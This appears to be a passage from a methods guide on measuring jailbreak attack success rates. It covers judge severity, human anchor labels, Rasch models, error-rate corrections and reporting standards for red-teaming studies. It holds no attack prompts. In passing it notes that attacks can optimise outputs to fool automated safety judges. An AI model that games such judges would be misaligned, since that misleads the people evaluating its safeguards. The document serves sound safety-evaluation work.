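A variable map places attacks and judges relative to one another, but it can't show whether the judges as a group are too lenient. Suppose every judge on a panel becomes one logit more lenient. Because the analyst centres the judges' severities, the fitted severities stay the same and every attack appears one logit stronger. An attack with a true success rate of 27% now seems to succeed 50% of the time. The model fits as well as before, so the shift doesn't appear in the residuals and can be detected only with labels from outside the panel.

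Whole panels err like this, in both directions. Maple and colleagues' judge ensemble flagged too many safe responses on its calibration set. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of frontier models with a panel of three judges. On 600 human-labelled responses, that panel erred the other way, missing 23.6% of the successes and wrongly flagging 2.3% of the failures. If half of all responses truly succeeded, a panel with these error rates would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 39%.

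The analyst needs reference labels that people set without seeing any judge's verdict. Studying the judges' disagreements can't replace these labels because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, a disagreement doesn't by itself show that either judge is wrong.

### Choosing the responses

An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses with trusted labels. Like the common responses that link judges, it should cover every attack, target model and category of request in the study, because some may be harder to judge than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests, for example, that subtle propaganda may be much harder to judge than explicit violence.

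The MLCommons calibration set shows how hard it is to get good coverage. Its 859 responses come from ten attacks and 12 target models but only 15 requests, while the benchmark has 264. It also has no responses from two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. This narrow coverage may partly explain why the judge's error rates on the set can't also be its error rates on the benchmark. Maple and colleagues also used the set to choose their judge ensemble, which probably makes the ensemble look better than it is. It is safer to use one part of the labelled responses to choose and tune judges and the other part only as anchors.

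*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of image-based jailbreaks, sampled 250 responses across bands of the judge's score to avoid filling the set with refusals, drawing more heavily from the two bands next to the cutoff. The human annotator and the judge agreed on 80% of them. With each band weighted to its true share of responses, switching to human labels changed the ASR by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, depending on the experimental condition. The main ordering did not change, but a comparison between the two most affected conditions would move by 10.6 points. The severity calculation needs the same weights, so a response with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten.

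An attack's stopping rule can also bias the choice of anchors. If the attack generates responses until a judge accepts one, that judge has influenced which responses exist. Anchors should come from all attempts, including those the judge rejected.

Two public datasets could supply a first set of anchors. JailbreakQR covers five attacks on four older models (Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4). JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, and people labelled 73 of the responses successful. It leaves out refusals, and Mu gives no figure for annotator agreement. Both datasets are only in English. They are useful for comparing a new judge with published ones, but a study of newer models still needs its own labels. It should also keep some of those labels private, since public anchors can end up in a judge's training data.

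### Writing the criterion

Labellers need a written criterion before they start, and it must state whether compliance is enough or the response must also be able to cause harm. The MLCommons standard keeps its scoring instructions in one document and the rules that turn scores into a verdict in another, so a team can change the rules without relabelling. Under the standard, annotators should also make a reasonable effort to decode encoded responses and then score them by their meaning.

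Borderline cases need explicit rules. Chang and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. They counted a response as a refusal if it kept the frame of the request but left out its content. Without such a rule, two careful labellers could disagree on every such response, and their disagreement would look like a difference in severity.

### Fixing the zero point

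There are two ways to tie the judges to the labels. One is to estimate a value θ for each anchor response from human ratings, fix it, and fit the judges against it:

$$\log\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n^{H} - C_j - F_k$$

The *H* marks a value that comes from humans and is held fixed, so only the judges' severities *C* and the thresholds *F* remain free. This requires many human ratings per response, because a response with a single "success" label has no finite θ.

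The alternative suits most jailbreak studies better. The analyst enters the agreed human label as the verdict of one more judge and sets that judge's severity to zero. This requires only one human label per response, and the other judges' severities no longer need to be centred. Each severity now measures how much more severe or lenient a judge is than the humans.

Suppose three judges have severities of −1.5, −0.9 and −0.6 on this scale. A fit without the human labels would centre the severities on zero, giving −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4, which hides the judges' average leniency of one logit. Adding the labels moves every attack down by one logit and leaves the distances between attacks unchanged.

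If the gap between judges and humans clearly differs between attack families, the analyst should anchor each family separately.

Exam boards often drop anchors that behave unexpectedly in a new fit. Doing this with jailbreaks can discard the responses on which all the judges contradict the humans, which are the evidence of shared leniency. Rereading those labels for mistakes is reasonable if someone also rereads a random sample of the undisputed ones, because correcting only the labels that the judges dispute would pull the human scale toward the judges.

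### Nine language models on a human scale

*Rating the Raters*, a study of hate speech by Sachdeva and Boudol, is the clearest example of fixing values from human ratings. They used a corpus in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about social media comments, from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. They fitted a scale to these answers, fixed the comments and questions at their fitted values, and then estimated the severities of nine language models. The 70 comments in this comparison each had more than 200 human annotations, so the fixed values were precise.

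All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, with an average of −0.56. A fit to the models alone would have set that average to zero. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), so replacing an old judge with a better model could by itself lower an ASR.

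Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart than on the human scale. A jailbreak scale built only from automated judges could likewise rank attacks well but misstate the distances between the most serious ones.

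For the same three questions, the thresholds between answer categories were out of order. The models' ratings of violence still agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so good agreement doesn't prove that a rating scale works. The questions may be part of the cause, since all three also had to be reduced to two categories on the human scale.

A model's severity depended on which questions the researchers asked and in what order. Reversing the order made most models more severe, significantly so for four of them, by 0.27 to 0.61 logits. All nine models were also more lenient on the question of whether a comment was hate speech than their overall severities predicted, and generally more severe than predicted on the three extreme questions. When a comment told an immigrant to learn the language, about 65% of the human raters called it dehumanising, but only 22% of the models did.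 A severity measured with a detailed rubric may therefore be wrong for the same model with a one-question prompt.

Severity also changed with the group a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had a significant adjustment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A single human anchor for the whole dataset would not remove these differences.

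### Twelve essay judges and their updates

Sunkavalli used the other method in the study of 12 essay judges, setting the severity of the human score to zero. The judges' average marks for the Portuguese essays ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed this difference. On a second set of essays, in English, the spread of the judges' severities was 8 to 15 times that of two trained human raters.

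Anchoring removed much of the shift but little of the other error. Before calibration, a judge's typical error was 191 points. Subtracting its average error on human-scored essays reduced this to 167 with ten essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. Also correcting the slope reduced it to 154. The first 30 essays remove most of the recoverable error, but about four-fifths of the original error remains because the judges' scores still differ from the humans' on particular essays.

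A test with a pass mark of 600 is closer to the jailbreak problem, and it shows that anchoring can make a pass rate roughly right while many individual decisions are still wrong. One severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, so its pass rate was 55 percentage points too low. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Its pass rate was then only 6 points too high, but 26% of its decisions were still wrong.

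All five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance would explain. In the table, a positive shift means the newer version is more lenient.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
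| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

The two Sonnet updates moved in opposite directions, so past updates don't predict the next one. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, and some of the shifts may come from its software instead of the models.

To detect such changes, Sunkavalli scored the same 20 essays with both versions and tested whether the average difference was zero. The test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the other, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. Without new anchors, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made identical essays look 133 points worse. Anchoring each version on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, leaving an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

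Several of the study's preregistered predictions failed. Sunkavalli had expected severity to change while agreement with humans stayed the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Correcting for severity reordered the judges' ranking by agreement no more than chance could, although the test could have missed small reversals. On three of four English essay sets, averaging repeated calls also did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human.

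The judges also seemed at first more likely than trained humans to let an overall impression affect their separate sub-scores, but when Sunkavalli compared the two on the same essays, the judges were no more likely to do so. The tests of calibration and monitoring were not preregistered, so they are weaker evidence than the severity results.

### What may carry over to jailbreaks

Some of these findings probably apply to jailbreak judges. Both studies used general-purpose language models as raters and found large differences in severity that agreement statistics did not show. The sensitivity to wording also matches what Zhang and Weng and colleagues found with safety judges. It therefore seems sensible to assume that a new judge version differs in severity until the anchors show otherwise.

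Success/failure verdicts require more anchors than essay scores do. Each essay receives a score out of 1,000, so 20 essays can estimate a version shift with a standard error of about 10 to 23 points. Among 20 success/failure verdicts, only one or two might change. If a judge and the humans disagree on 20% of the anchors, as in the study of image jailbreaks, 100 anchors yield 20 disagreements, and the standard error is at least 0.45 logits. Reducing it to 0.2 takes at least 500 anchors. Judges that produce a finer score, such as StrongREJECT and JADES, may need fewer if the analyst compares the scores before applying a cutoff.

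Severities estimated on one set of texts may not apply to another. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severities moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. The judges also compressed the scale on two of the four English essay sets, marking weak essays too generously compared with strong ones, and did the opposite on another set. If jailbreak judges behave similarly, subtracting a constant will overcorrect some attacks and undercorrect others.

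Nobody has yet tested whether an anchored Rasch scale stays accurate when attacks change. Students and social media users don't usually write to fool a language model judge, but an attack can optimise its output to do so. An anchor set made before such an attack existed may be of little use for scoring that attack's responses.

### Labellers have severities too

Setting the human labellers' severity to zero makes their standard the zero point of the whole scale. If one person labels every anchor and is half a logit more lenient than other qualified people, every attack appears half a logit stronger.

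Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had one person check 618 responses from an experiment on combined jailbreak defences. The labeller counted 494 as successes and the automated graders counted 402. The graders may have been too severe or the labeller too lenient, and labels from one person can't show which. The labeller later gave the same labels 93% of the time, but this doesn't rule out leniency, because a consistently lenient person would also repeat their labels.

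*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to human ratings. Fifteen trained people had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three relatively severe. One of the severe raters also tended to use the middle of the scale. In the raw scores, a T5 model came first among the language models. After adjustment for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both it and the human-written summaries.

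The differences between raters are more convincing than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe their results as a proof of concept, fitted a separate model to each source and could not estimate one with source as a facet, so it is unclear whether the 19 sets of values share a zero point. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a severe rater would lower every source's scores by a similar amount, and correcting for severity should hardly change the ranking.

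For jailbreak anchors, at least three people should label a common subset, and the remaining responses can rotate among pairs of them. The analyst can then estimate each person's severity and set the panel's average to zero. The MLCommons set falls short of this because one person alone labelled all but 40 of its responses. At most those 40 can be used to compare that person's severity with anyone else's.

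Before averaging the labels, the team should read the responses on which the labellers disagree. If one labeller counted useless instructions as a success and another did not, the written criterion is unclear, and the team should rewrite it and relabel those responses. Averaging makes sense only for disagreements that remain when the labellers apply the same criterion.

### A schedule for rescoring the anchors

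The intervals below are starting points for a study that uses judges hosted by outside companies. A judge that runs with fixed weights on the team's own computers needs fewer routine checks.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before the main run | Have every judge rate the full anchor set, and estimate its severity relative to the human panel. |
| At the start and end of each batch | Have every judge rate about 20 fixed responses at temperature zero. |
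| After any change of model version, prompt, cutoff or parsing rule | Give the judge a new label and have it rate the full anchor set before its verdicts enter the study. |
| Every month while the study runs | Repeat the full anchor set, even if no provider has announced a change. |
| When a new attack family or target model enters | Have people label some of its responses, and add them without removing the old anchors. |
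| Every six months, or when the criterion changes | Have the labellers relabel a random part of the set without seeing their earlier labels. |

The 20-response check will catch lost access, a new output format or a drastic change in behaviour. Sunkavalli discovered the loss of Claude Sonnet 4 through a similar check with 12 essays. However, 20 responses are too few to detect a moderate shift in yes/no verdicts. Detecting a one-logit shift with 80% power requires about 35 changed verdicts, or 350 anchors if one verdict in ten changes.

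When comparing two runs, the analyst should count the verdicts that changed in each direction, because random changes tend to cancel out. Suppose 25 of 400 verdicts change, 20 from failure to success and 5 from success to failure. The judge has become ln(20/5) = 1.39 logits more lenient, with a standard error of 0.50, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 0.4% of the time. The analyst should treat the judge as two judges, one before the change and one after. If the date of the change is unknown, the verdicts since the last clean check could have come from either version, so the new version should rate those stored responses again.

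## Turning the estimates into an attack success rate

Readers of a jailbreak study usually want a percentage, so the analyst has to convert each attack's strength from logits into a rate. The conversion requires a *reference judge*, because the model predicts a different rate for each level of judge severity. The reference can be a named judge such as the HarmBench classifier, a hypothetical judge of average severity, or the human panel that supplied the anchor labels. The resulting *severity-adjusted rate* is the attack success rate (ASR) that the model predicts the reference judge would report.

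### From a strength to a rate

If an attack produced *N* responses with values θ₁ to θ_N, and the reference judge has severity *C*, then

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_n-C)}}$$

The analyst converts each response's θ to a probability, then averages the probabilities. Suppose 60% of an attack's responses are refusals at θ = −6, 25% are borderline at 0, and 15% are blatant successes at +4. A judge with a severity of zero would accept 27% of the responses. A judge one logit more lenient would accept 34%, and a judge one logit more severe would accept 21%. Averaging the θ values first gives −3, which converts to only 5% for the zero-severity judge.

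If the reference judge rated all the responses, its ratings give the ASR directly. The conversion is useful when it rated only a common subset and other judges rated the rest.

Responses on which every judge agreed have no finite θ in a joint or conditional fit. Marginal and Bayesian fits give each of them a range of plausible values, and the analyst should average the probability over that range. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), a method for combining judges' ratings, instead calculates each item's mean θ, finds the rating each judge would be expected to give at that value, and averages over the judges. This keeps the items in order, which is enough for a ranking, but it can bias a rate, because the probability at the mean θ is not the mean probability.

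An attack-level fit must also account for variation between responses. Suppose an attack's log-odds under the reference judge are −2, and its responses vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2.2 logits. Converting −2 directly to a probability gives 12%, but averaging the probabilities across responses gives an expected rate of about 24%.

The analyst can get a 95% interval for each attack's success rate with a cluster bootstrap over requests. In each resample, the analyst re-estimates the reference judge's severity and converts every attack to a rate. The middle 95% of an attack's rates is its interval. If the severe judge in the example has a severity of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4, that uncertainty alone gives an interval from 17% to 26%. An error in the reference judge's severity moves every attack's rate in the same direction, so the analyst should calculate the difference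 between two attacks within each resample.

A severity-adjusted rate is a prediction of how often the reference judge would call an attack successful, which may differ from the true success rate. It can be precise and still wrong if that judge counts useless responses as successes or misses harmful ones. Using the human panel as the reference helps only if the judges differ from the humans mainly in severity.

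### Correcting for false alarms and misses

Estimating the true rate α requires the judge's *sensitivity* (TPR) and *false-positive rate* (FPR), the shares of true successes and of true failures that it accepts. Solving the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), for α gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, an observed ASR of 18% means a true rate of (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, or 180 in total.

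Suppose one attack produces confusing text that raises the judge's false-positive rate to 0.15. The same 18% acceptance rate then corresponds to a true success rate of 0.03/0.75 = 4%. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 successes and 144 of the 960 failures. An analyst who applied the usual error rates to this attack would report 10%, two and a half times the true rate.

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's index. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error in the ASR. On the GCG responses from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation had a TPR of 27% and an FPR of 4.5%, so the correction would magnify errors more than fourfold.

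### Error rates of real judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Mu and Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels. The table gives error rates for five of the paper's judges on JailMeter-Eva, where 22% of the 330 responses were true successes, and on HarmBench's validation set, where about 45% of the 596 were. It also includes two judges that accepted very few responses. The error rates follow from the published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores. The last column applies the formula to a hypothetical attack with a true success rate of 5%.

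| Judge | Dataset | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | ASR on the dataset | Expected ASR at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | JailMeter-Eva | 92% | 3.9% | 23% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | JailMeter-Eva | 89% | 5.8% | 24% | 10% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | JailMeter-Eva | 75% | 11.7% | 26% | 15% |
| HarmBench classifier | HarmBench validation | 97% | 16% | 53% | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | HarmBench validation | 65% | 13% | 36% | 15% |
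| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | HarmBench validation | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | HarmBench validation | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 1% |

On JailMeter-Eva, all three judges give an ASR close to the human figure, even though the JailbreakBench prompt makes three times as many errors as JADES. The prompt's 30 false alarms and 18 misses nearly cancel. A weaker attack would have fewer successes to miss, so the errors would no longer cancel. Matching the human ASR on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

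The comparison also shows a limit of the Rasch model, because a difference in severity alone cannot explain how the JailbreakBench prompt and JADES differ. Greater leniency raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but the JailbreakBench prompt has a lower sensitivity than JADES and a higher false-positive rate.

These rates should not be reused in another study. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals, which most judges easily mark as failures, so false-positive rates will usually be lower on a full set of responses. Gao used small models with a short, untuned prompt, so a better prompt might have found more of the successes. Even a fixed classifier's error rates can change on new data. The HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 97% in Gao's comparison but missed 21 of the 48 successes in the GCG experiment. Correcting its 3.2% ASR in that experiment with Gao's error rates would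 give an estimated true rate of −16%.

Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are true successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* made a similar adjustment. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but ignores missed successes, so Gao notes that it does not help judges with low recall. Dividing the result by recall corrects for missed successes, but precision still depends on how often the attack succeeds. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 on the validation set. If the true ASR were 5%, the same error rates would give it a precision of only 0.24. The classifier would be expected to report an ASR of 20%, and multiplying that by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

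### Combining human labels with many verdicts

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes this uncertainty. For *n* judge verdicts and a labelled set with *m*₁ successes and *m*₀ failures, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

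With 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the standard error for the judge that reports 18% when the true rate is 10% is 3.7 percentage points if the labels are half successes and half failures. It falls to 3.1 if the labels are a random sample, with about 20 successes and 180 failures. For a weak attack, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so most of the labels should be failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to divide the remaining budget.

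In simulations, intervals that included both sources of uncertainty contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. However, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

Sometimes using the judge doesn't improve the estimate. In the example, the 200 random labels alone would estimate the true rate with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is smaller than the corrected figure's. Even unlimited judge verdicts would not make the corrected figure as precise as the labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that a judge whose sensitivity and specificity (1 − FPR) are both 90% improves on human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge with both below about 85% never does. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough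 to improve on the labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of a random labelled sample. It starts with the human success rate and adjusts it according to how typical the sample looks to the judge:

$$\hat\alpha = H + \lambda\,(\text{ASR}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{labelled}})$$

*H* is the share of labelled responses that the humans called successes, and λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the humans accept 10% of the labelled responses, the judge accepts 19% of those and 18% of the rest, and λ is 0.41, then the estimate is 9.6%. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, the lowest of the three methods. When the judge is uninformative, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches *H*.

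This approach assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the attack's responses, or that the analyst has weighted them to match. The error-rate correction can use a balanced set or labels from an earlier batch, but it assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how a shared correction can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between models. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Mistral Large, the judge, had a Youden's index of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the estimated deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates gave an interval too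 wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the difference at 14.9 points.

On mathematics questions, the judge's index did not differ detectably between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a significant difference where there was almost none. These were exam questions, but the same problem arises when one judge scores two attacks. A study that corrects for errors should label responses from each attack and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

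A team may only need to show that the true rate is below some limit *L*. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small labelled set and many judge verdicts. When the true rate equals *L*, a judge should report an ASR of FPR + (TPR − FPR)*L*. The test takes this value as its threshold and lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the verdicts and the error rates.

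If the limit is 25% and the judge marks 90% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones as successes, the unadjusted threshold for the judge's ASR is 30%. With 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels, 20 of them successes, the adjusted threshold is 25%. The team can claim that the attack is below the limit only if the judge's ASR is under this threshold, which corresponds to an estimated true rate under 19%. An ordinary test on the 100 labels alone would require a rate under 18%. Adding the 10,000 verdicts raises that cutoff by less than one percentage point because almost all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

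Feng and colleagues tried the method on toxic comments, hate speech and responses from a chatbot. It clearly beat human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Prediction-powered inference usually had more statistical power, but it doesn't provide the judge's error rates, which help a team choose a judge. The test relies on approximations that become less accurate with very few labels or very rare successes. A team should not use the same labels to choose the judge and to run the test.

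### Success as a category

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate error rates without trusted labels. It applies the method to patient records, where the true answer to a question may be unavailable. The jailbreak version is a *latent-class model* in which every response belongs to one of two hidden classes, success or failure, and each judge has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate.

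The software can start by treating the majority verdict on each response as correct. It then calculates each judge's error rates against those provisional answers, uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each response is a success, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. For three judges with error rates of 0.90 and 0.10 and a true rate of 10%, a response that two judges accept and one rejects has a probability of

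$$\frac{0.1\times0.9\times0.9\times0.1}{0.1\times0.9\times0.9\times0.1+0.9\times0.1\times0.1\times0.9} = 50\%$$

A majority vote would count the response as a success. If all three judges accept it, it has a 99% probability of being a success. Averaging these probabilities over an attack's responses gives the attack's estimated success rate. The basic model assumes the same underlying rate for all responses, so an analyst comparing attacks should estimate a separate rate for each one.

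The model can handle incomplete designs, as the user's guide to the statistical program Stan explains. But it needs an assumption about which hidden class is success, usually that most judges accept true successes more often than failures.

Hidden classes, like the ideal ratings in the hierarchical rater model, fit partial answers less well than clear refusals or full compliance, because partial answers are harder for every judge to rate. The latent-class model assumes that judges err independently within each class, and this assumption fails when a class mixes easy and hard responses. A response-level Rasch model allows for these differences by giving each response its own θ.

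On an ordered five-point scale, the latent-class model needs 20 free parameters per judge, against four for a Rasch model with personal thresholds and five for Ahn's method (one for discrimination and four for thresholds). Ahn proves that the Dawid–Skene model needs several times as many items as this method to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct. The advantage of Ahn's method comes from using the order of the categories, so it should disappear for success/failure verdicts, where both methods need two parameters per judge.

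### When judges share errors

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 10% of the time and all the judges wrongly mark the same additional 5% of responses as successes. The latent-class model will estimate a 15% success rate and give those additional responses a probability of success close to 1, while the Rasch model will overestimate the attack's strength.

Such errors are plausible because language-model judges share training data and model families, as Hossain and colleagues point out. Unanimous verdicts don't rule them out. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure of disagreement is zero for a unanimous panel whether the panel is right or wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They were right on 91% of those, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent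 judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Majority voting also depends on judges making independent errors. Suppose three judges each mark 90% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones as successes. If their errors are independent, the majority would mark 97% and 3%, so an attack with a true success rate of 10% would score 12%, compared with 18% from a single judge. If the judges make identical errors, the majority also gives 18%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared the majority with the best single judge on three datasets. The majority was 0.2 points better on one and 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on the others. The Dawid–Skene model and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

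Using a single fixed judge makes the scoring rule consistent, but a study should not treat its verdicts as the truth. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurements, warn that assuming one method is free of error biases the estimated error rates of the others. Suppose the reference judge marks 90% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is 10%, half of the responses it marks as successes are failures. A perfect judge would mark those as failures and, scored against the reference judge, appear to have a sensitivity of 50%.

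| Method for success/failure verdicts | Main assumption | Parameters per judge | Human labels | Effect of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed judge | Its errors are small, or equal across attacks | None | None | Its errors go straight into the ASR |
| Majority vote | Most judges are right about each response | None | None | The vote repeats them |
| Rasch model | Judges differ only in severity | 1 | Only to tie the scale to a human standard | Attack strengths shift |
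| Dawid–Skene | Two classes, with independent errors in each | 2 | None with three or more judges | The model treats them as correct |
| Error-rate correction | Error rates are the same in the labelled set and the study | 2 | Successes and failures | Corrected if the labels cover them |
| Prediction-powered inference | Labels come from a random or correctly weighted sample | None, but one weight λ | A sample from each attack | Corrected on average |

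### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The Rasch model is most useful for comparing attacks scored by different judges. It is a poor substitute for human labels when estimating how often an attack truly succeeds.

| Question | Available data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack do these judges rate highest? | Every judge rated every response | Average the ASRs, and fit a Rasch model to get distances in logits |
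| How do attacks scored by different judges compare? | Stored responses and overlapping verdicts | Rasch model, with rates for one reference judge |
| Which responses are probably successes? | Three or more varied judges and few partial answers | Dawid–Skene, checked against some labels |
| What is the true rate? | A random labelled sample from each attack and many verdicts | Prediction-powered inference |
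| What is the true rate? | A balanced or older labelled set | Error-rate correction, if the error rates still hold |
| Is the true rate below a limit? | A small labelled set and many verdicts from an accurate judge | The test by Feng and colleagues |
| What is the true rate of a rare success? | A judge with many false alarms | A larger set of human labels |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. They also ask researchers to report judge performance separately for each attack and target model. Fiedler gives a checklist for corrected estimates. Combining their advice with the requirements of the Rasch model, a report should state:

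- the success criterion, the number of attempts per request and how they become one result, with the code
- each judge's model version, prompt and cutoff, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable verdicts
- the raw ASR from every judge, alongside any adjusted figure
- whether the main figure is raw, severity-adjusted or corrected for errors, and which reference judge or estimator it uses
- for a severity-adjusted rate, the judges' severities with intervals, the estimation method, the tests for interactions, and any judges left out
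- for a corrected rate, the sensitivity, false-positive rate and Youden's index for each attack and target model, with intervals
- how many successes and failures people labelled, how the team chose them, and whether it also used them to choose the judge
- which sources of uncertainty the intervals include, such as requests, responses, labels and repeated judge calls
- any attack for which the judge's index is low or differs clearly from the others, with a correspondingly weaker claim about that attack
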